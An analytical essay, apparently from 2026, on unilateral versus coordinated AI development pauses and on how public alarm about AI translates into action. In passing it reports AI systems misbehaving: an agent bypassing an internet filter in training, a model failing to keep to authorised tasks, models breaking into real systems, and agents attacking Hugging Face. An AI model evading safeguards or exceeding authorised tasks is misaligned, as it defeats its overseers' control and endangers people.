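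People confuse a unilateral pause with a joint one when they argue. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both stop training new models. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

### Plans A and C

Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, his attack on the strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, sorts the alternatives into two groups. Plan A means working for a global pause. Plan C covers what to do without one. Buterin, who dislikes Plan C, summarises it in four steps:

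1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

If the careful companies are eight months ahead when they reach the second step, they have up to eight months to study a dangerous model before a careless rival has one like it. If they had all stopped for good a year earlier, the careless rival would be in front and nobody would have that time to study the model. This is Alexander's main reason for opposing SURA, which appeals to the same people and companies that Plan C relies on.

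The two plans also need different preparation. Mowshowitz, a critic of the essay, reports that Alexander thinks a global pause (Plan A) needs public awareness, educated politicians and technology to check that everyone complies. Plan C needs people inside the companies who understand the alignment problem. Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, and he thinks humanity survives through Plan C in a large share of the futures where it survives at all, so he would campaign for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He also thinks SURA makes even a global pause less likely.

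Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks most of the actions in question help both plans, though not equally. Plan C would suffer if every careful company and researcher stopped, but it isn't obvious that it would suffer if a few more did. He adds that the world needs people working on both plans, but a particular campaigner can concentrate on one.

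He is unsure how likely Plan C is to work. Aligning a superintelligence in those conditions could be nearly hopeless, or difficult but possible. Damaging Plan C does less harm if it was unlikely to work anyway.

Plan C also needs a pause, a weakness that this exchange leaves aside. The careful companies would have to recognise the critical moment and trust one another just when going on alone would be most tempting. They may also have very little time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his second essay on pacing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

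### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Under Geoffrey Irving's time-limited pause, a company would stop building more powerful models and move the staff to alignment research and to products based on its existing models. If nobody followed, it would start building more powerful models again. Alexander says SURA lacks this fallback.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the right to resume matters. Two companies lead the field, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if both race and 5 percent if both stop. If one stops for good and the other takes the lead, the risk is 25 percent, because the company that stopped was the more careful one. Let q be the probability that the second company also stops. The risk after the first company stops is then 5q + 25(1 − q) percent, or 25 − 20q percent, which is below 20 percent only if q is more than 0.25.

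Now suppose the first company resumes after a short trial, and a failed trial leaves the risk at 21 percent because the company has lost some of its lead. The risk becomes 5q + 21(1 − q), or 21 − 16q. This is below 20 if q is more than about 6 percent, so a company could have good reason to try even if it thinks its rival will almost certainly ignore it.

The people in this dispute would put in different numbers.

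| Assumption | Stopping for good pays if q exceeds | A short trial pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 6% |
| Other developers carry on, so the risk is still 15% when both companies stop | 50% | 17% |
| The rival is reckless, so the risk is 35% if one company stops for good and 22% after a failed trial | 50% | 12% |
| The rival slows down once nobody is chasing it, so the risk falls below 20% even if it doesn't stop | Any chance is enough | Any chance is enough |

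Anthropic's public argument supports the assumption that one company stopping alone adds risk. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports Anthropic's June statement that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Mowshowitz thinks a company racing to lead pushes its rivals to race too, which points towards the last row. Both could be partly right, because the company left in front might be more careless but less hurried.

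Whether a rival follows may also depend on the kind of pause. A rival that carries on can take the whole market if the first company stops for good, but gains much less if that company will be back in three months. With a short pause, however, the rival can simply wait for it to end. A trial pause would probably work best if the company said in advance what its rival had to do, and by when, for the pause to continue.

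The example also covers only the risk of catastrophe. A real company loses revenue and perhaps staff when it stops, and its shareholders may not accept those losses for a small chance of making everyone safer.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, previously committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if rivals continued. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, includes the change in a list of complaints, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses along with Amodei's reply.

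Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying the release of Mythos, one of its most powerful models. The company held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reports. The delay was Anthropic's largest known sacrifice of the year, and it came in the months after the company withdrew its promise to make such a sacrifice.

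OpenAI stopped several times. Its paper *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent bypassed an internet filter during training, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by early December, about two months after the planned release of GPT-6.1, and Mowshowitz was calling it the latest frontier model.

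These were unilateral pauses, but they provide little evidence about Irving's proposal. OpenAI stopped to fix its own problems and resumed when it chose to. It did not offer to stay paused if Anthropic or Google paused too.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

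He said that pacing does not mean halting training. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because early models could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This partly supports Plan C, because a month of study is worth more when the model resembles the dangerous one, but a company that waits for the most informative moment may notice it too late.

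In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run from November to January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Freedom Bunker, he said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if security and alignment work wasn't satisfactory by January. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

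Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. But Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Most progress would continue because Anthropic's researchers would keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed. In his model, the 14-day rule has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI system. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would delay it by about two months. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

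Both men may be right, which would weaken the case for this kind of pause. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead by pausing for six weeks and still give humanity less than one extra week. The waiting period looks like a better use of the same sacrifice.

Tech Trenches raises the more basic objection that no outsider saw the original November date and none will see training begin. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November and went public ten days later, so the delay did not hold up anything it was selling at the time. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

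### Did any rival follow?

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis were among the executives who supported the first essay. OpenAI has since kept part of its promise to match Anthropic on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expected research to continue at the same speed and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

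No company seems to have delayed a training run because Anthropic did. The latest of these accounts appeared only days after the second essay, so a company still might. But Anthropic announced its delay without asking other companies to match it, and Amodei asked for legislation. The year's events therefore suggest that the chance of other companies following is low, but they don't show whether it is above or below 6 percent.

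Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy for influencing its rivals the Race to the Top. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This suggests that rivals will copy evaluators more readily than a slowdown, because a company can adopt evaluators and keep racing, while copying a slowdown means giving up some speed.

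Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that leading speeds up the field. He says in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Calvin's list, however, includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic believes this, it can never stop for longer than its lead lasts, and its rivals know that.

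OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but this would give companies only a rough check on whether a rival had slowed down. They would have to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training. Perplexity would also miss much of what reinforcement learning adds later, so a company could keep its perplexity steady and still make its agents much better at hacking. The measure would be more useful if evaluators could also see what the company's chips were doing.

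### Zarkesh and the cost of distrust

Shaya Zarkesh's open letter to his former colleagues suggests another reason why rivals might not follow Anthropic's example, which is that the company has alienated them. He thinks Anthropic's need to lead comes from distrust, especially of Altman and OpenAI, and that this distrust has turned the companies whose help it most needs into opponents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

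In the two-company example, distrust lowers Anthropic's estimate of the chance that OpenAI would follow a pause, so Anthropic is less likely to try one. Distrust may also lower the actual chance, because OpenAI's managers have less reason to do a favour for people who treat them as villains.

Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, as two people who happen to be in a position to shape humanity's future together. He criticises Amodei for giving only one sentence to an important safety disclosure by OpenAI. He also praises Anthropic's research and its sacrifices for safety, and admits that he himself was once too prejudiced against Altman.

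His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it neglected safety, and OpenAI's partial retreat on evaluators gives them a recent reason to doubt it. Conversation alone won't restore trust, but the companies could start without it, as Soviet and American scientists did when they met at Pugwash while their governments distrusted each other. The companies could begin with an exchange so small that neither loses much if the other cheats. For example, Anthropic could extend its 14-day wait to 30 days for as long as OpenAI does the same and lets METR check it.

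### Could a country stop first?

SURA also asks countries to restrict AI whatever others do. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker, he says America's lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A country that is nine months ahead and stops for six has a three-month lead left, so an early pause could use up time it would want later, when its models were more dangerous.

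Lifland would take that risk. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume and go as slowly as it could without losing. His plan is similar to Irving's trial, but on the scale of a country.

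Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei seems to think careful choices and a year or two of extra work could make the risk very small, and a lead of several months covers a fair part of that time. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years. No American lead is that long, so on his view a domestic slowdown can't be enough and China's agreement is essential.

In the autumn, neither government showed much interest in the slowdown. Alberto reports that Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. An actual American pause would be harder to dismiss that way, since the United States would be the one giving something up.

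### Would fewer accidents mean no ban?

Alexander's claim that work for one plan can damage the other has a counterpart in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. The paper describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research needed to make it so. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that threatened them.

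The paper gives different advice for each story. People who hope for a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for it. People who rely on detecting and disabling dangerous systems should try very hard to prevent accidents. The two conflict if only an accident would lead to a ban, because a safety team that prevents every small accident may also prevent the one that would have persuaded governments to act.

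Suppose a minor accident would raise the chance of a lasting ban by five percentage points, and a ban would cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 5 percent. The accident would reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points, or 60 million fewer expected deaths. On those figures, an engineer who quietly fixed the fault before it caused the accident would have done harm.

She still shouldn't leave the fault alone. She can't know that the accident will stay small, and the people it injures haven't agreed to serve as a warning. If the public learned that she had allowed the accident, they might blame her and lose interest in the ban. The accident might also frighten a government into speeding up its own military AI.

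If a careful AI company prevents its own accidents, governments may still learn from accidents at a careless one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide and spared the country most of its effects. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, and Congress still tightened the law on new drugs in 1962.

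The engineer can also fix the fault and publish what nearly happened. Near misses frighten people less than deaths do, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and still helped persuade Amodei that the industry had to slow down. The attack did not lead to a ban, however. Cappelen and colleagues are looking for a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, so governments would have to keep enforcing it long after people had forgotten the accident that led to it.

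## Does alarm move the public to act or to give up?

A ban on dangerous AI research would have to survive many elections, so voters would have to keep caring about it. People who resign from AI companies in protest also hope the public will put pressure on the companies, and so do many who stay. In the United States, a clear majority already wants AI to slow down, but far fewer treat the issue as a reason to vote, march or give up their chatbots.

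### What Americans tell pollsters

In an Associated Press and NORC poll released in early October, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right, and 8 percent said it is too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with half of Republicans.

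Most of these people want AI development to slow down rather than stop. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, just over a week after Coxon resigned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried about AI models harming people on their own, and an even larger share worried about people using models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country had to compete with China and hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs.

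Most voters already wanted to slow AI development before the resignations and incidents of 2026, so those events can't have created that majority. In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for a think tank, the AI Policy Institute, and 72 percent wanted to slow AI development, while 8 percent wanted to speed it up (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). The figure in the 2026 poll is lower, but the two polls worded the question differently, so this doesn't show that support has fallen.

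Polls disagree much more about how many people fear extinction. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) covered this in early summer. The pollster David Shor posted a figure in the autumn, which Mowshowitz quotes. An ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, followed in October.

| What pollsters asked about | Who answered | Result |
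|---|---|---|
| Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (29 May to 3 June) | 3,008 registered voters | 27% said it was likely |
| Whether AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival (autumn) | Voters | 64% said this was very or somewhat likely |
| How high the risk of human extinction from AI is (October) | US adults | 33% said it was high |

One person could consistently give all these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent can truthfully say that AI could threaten humanity's survival, that the risk is high, and that extinction is unlikely. Campaigners who quote only the 64 percent make the public sound more frightened than it is.

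### Why so few make it a priority

The Argument also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent included AI. Of all voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but left AI off their list. That means about 2 percent of all voters, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction, listed AI. Among everyone else, the share was between 5 and 6 percent. Rounding matters with numbers this small, but voters who expect extinction seem hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue.

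The autumn's alarm didn't make AI voters' top priority. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026, Gallup) reported on 29 October that voters' leading priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

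One reason is that people can tell a pollster AI should slow down without weighing it against their other concerns. To rank AI high on a list of issues, they have to put it ahead of something else, such as rent or a parent's medical bills. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks voters treat the danger as theoretical until they see its effects in their own lives. His poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most.

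Many people also have mixed feelings. In the October poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. A voter who does care about AI has no obvious way to express that, because few Americans think either party would handle AI better than the other.

But people can feel strongly about an issue they rank low. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue in Shor's spring surveys, and abortion has influenced votes. Jain recalls that polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. He thinks opinion on AI could shift as suddenly.

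Politicians may not wait to find out whether alarm moves the public to act or to give up. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms, and only 6 percent included AI or data centres. A senator who trusts her staff's judgment would see little to gain from a fight with the AI companies, even if two thirds of her voters would agree with her.

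### Coxon's post and the events around it

Coxon's announcement drew far more views than earlier resignations had. It had more than 170 million about a week later, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million for Leike's 2024 post and about 1 million in two days for Sharma's in February 2026. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, and the celebrity site TMZ asked Matt Damon about human extinction.

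Voters seem to have noticed too. Early in the year, Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Shor wrote that AI's importance had risen as much in the past week as in the previous year. It had reached 22nd place, about level with crime. Mowshowitz doesn't date the post, so the week Shor describes may not be the week Coxon resigned.

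Even if it was, Coxon can't take all the credit. Leike and Sharma were more senior and gave broadly similar warnings, so something other than the message must explain much of the difference. Several other things had happened by September:

- Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result had made people outside the industry ready to listen.
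- In the week Coxon left, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).
- Hubinger's public support and Amodei's first essay on pacing followed within days of the resignation.
- Americans had turned against data centres in February and March. By September more than 70 percent opposed having one near them, Lichtenberg reports.

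Lichtenberg also suggests that the post set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

Politicians reacted faster than voters did. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Soares told a reporter that he had gone to Washington that autumn to meet one member of Congress, but about six came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left. But the House had just begun a seven-week recess, and according to Understanding AI, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year.

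That delay matters if public attention is short-lived. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which people discover a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, realise how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest as another problem takes its place. Something similar happened with AI after 2023. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that more than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause, and then "we moved on" and used AI to plan children's birthday parties. Downs noticed that agencies and programmes created during a period of alarm usually outlast it. A law passed in October could therefore have done more than the same bill passed the following spring, when fewer people may be paying attention.

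It isn't clear how much of the interest in AI seen in September had faded by November. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, but AI was well behind them in September too. To measure any decline, Shor would have to ask about the same 39 issues again.

### Fear with nothing to do about it

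Two days after Coxon's post, Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what people should do. Psychologists who study fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them, would recognise this problem.

Kim Witte proposed the best-known theory of fear appeals, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

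In Witte's account, people who think a threat is small ignore the warning, while those who are frightened and believe they can do something useful try to control the danger. Frightened people who see nothing useful to do try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the person warning them is exaggerating or manipulating them. If Witte is right, a warning about AI can produce some of the denial and cynicism that the people giving it complain about.

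Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, sounds close to that point. He told the Associated Press he could imagine driverless trucks taking his job, and compared the larger danger to the film *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

Frightening messages did better in the largest review of the research than Witte's theory might suggest. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61 percent of the people who saw one moved further in the intended direction than the average person in a comparison group. The messages worked better when they included ways for people to protect themselves and when they recommended a single act instead of a lasting habit. The researchers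 found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues applied a stricter test in *Threatening Communication* (2013), accepting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people also had high efficacy. This small set of studies suggests that fear alone can change what people say more easily than how they behave.

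Almost all of this research is about health. A smoker can protect herself by quitting, but no individual can protect herself from a dangerous AI model, so climate change is a closer comparison. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message was the most effective at making people willing to share information on social media. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. A post that got 170 million views but led to no march of similar scale would fit that pattern.

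### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics, including Liguori, instead fear that people who worry about extinction will forget the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophe from AI, its present effects on society, such as bias, or its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

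The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of Liguori's argument, that frightening stories make people worry less about other things. The study didn't test whether such stories take up news coverage or parliamentary time, which are more limited than a person's capacity for worry. Participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas the public heard about extinction for weeks in September.

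Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, not fatalism. Researchers could test for fatalism by showing one group a warning like Coxon's and another group the same warning with a short letter to send to their representative, then later checking who had contacted a politician. Witte would expect the warning alone to do little, or even to discourage people from acting.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners who talk directly about extinction won't build the movement they need. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a similar case, and cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, would start with jobs, surveillance and children, because people already feel those problems. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a broad movement would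 drop extinction and get a law about something else.

In September, a blunt warning about extinction won more attention than any earlier campaign on AI risk, which counts against the claim that talk of extinction can't move anyone. The events of that month also support the view of John Sherman, who runs a group that explains the risk to ordinary people. He told Transformer that the task had shifted from persuading people that superintelligence is bad to persuading them "that they can make a difference".

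### Worried people who keep using AI

Americans used AI more as they grew more worried about it. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 found that 48 percent used AI at least once a month, up from 42 percent in June, and that 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points from two years earlier. Use may be higher, since in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), 3,382 of 5,660 adults, or about 60 percent, said they had used an AI service in the past week. But Epoch's survey was online, which probably attracted more people comfortable with technology, while most of Fox's respondents spoke to an interviewer by telephone.

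Young people most clearly combine use of AI with worry about it. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, and their worry had risen by 13 points, almost twice the average national increase. In the October poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, a larger share than in any older group.

People say they care about their personal data but hand it to companies every day. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow suggest that the reason is digital resignation, rather than hypocrisy or a lack of worry. By this they mean that people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In an earlier survey of about 1,500 Americans, Turow and his colleagues found that 58 percent both wanted such control and had come to accept that they had little of it.

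Draper and Turow think this resignation is reasonable and that companies encourage it. For example, a firm that buries its data practices in a long privacy policy teaches people that trying to understand them is a waste of time. Companies that use AI can have the same effect without intending to. A student who dislikes chatbots may use one because her classmates do, and an office worker may have no way to turn off the assistant in her email. Their continued use is weak evidence that they approve.

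Half of Americans say AI is good for them, so resignation doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. A person can find a chatbot useful and still want the government to slow AI companies down.

### QuitGPT, street protests and data centres

Users did act in early 2026, when they had an easy alternative. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to let the US Defense Department use its models, after Anthropic refused to give the department unrestricted access. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent and that Anthropic's Claude reached the top of the app store. Within days, Altman called the deal "rushed" and said OpenAI would change it to rule out surveillance of US citizens.

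A rise of 300 percent means four times the usual number, which could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Altman also had reasons to give way besides the boycott, including an open letter from nearly 1,000 employees of OpenAI and Google. QuitGPT later counted 1.2 million participants on its website, but that figure apparently included people who had not cancelled anything. Joining the boycott was easy because it took little effort or sacrifice. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude was still paying a frontier AI company, or at least using its product, so the boycott punished OpenAI without slowing AI.

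Far fewer people went out to protest. About 50 gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in March, and hundreds marched in London. Later that month, the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. In April, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's San Francisco home, and the campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

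Fear of extinction has led to mass protest before. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that autumn voters in most of the states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it. The campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand that anyone could understand and vote on. AI campaigners have so far mostly asked companies for conditional promises, or the government for tools that might one day help to slow development, and these requests are hard to turn into a slogan or a ballot question.

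Opponents of data centres have a simpler demand and can address it to someone nearby. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes protests against data centres across the United States in July. Lichtenberg cites a count that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in November called data centres a major factor in their vote.

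Most of these people were worried about electricity bills, water and noise, so their success doesn't show that warnings of extinction work. A company that loses one site can also often build at another. But CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre near them, which suggests that people who are uneasy about AI in general will act when they have a local decision to fight. Residents can speak at a planning meeting and see the result within months, but they have no similar meeting to attend when a company decides to start a training run.
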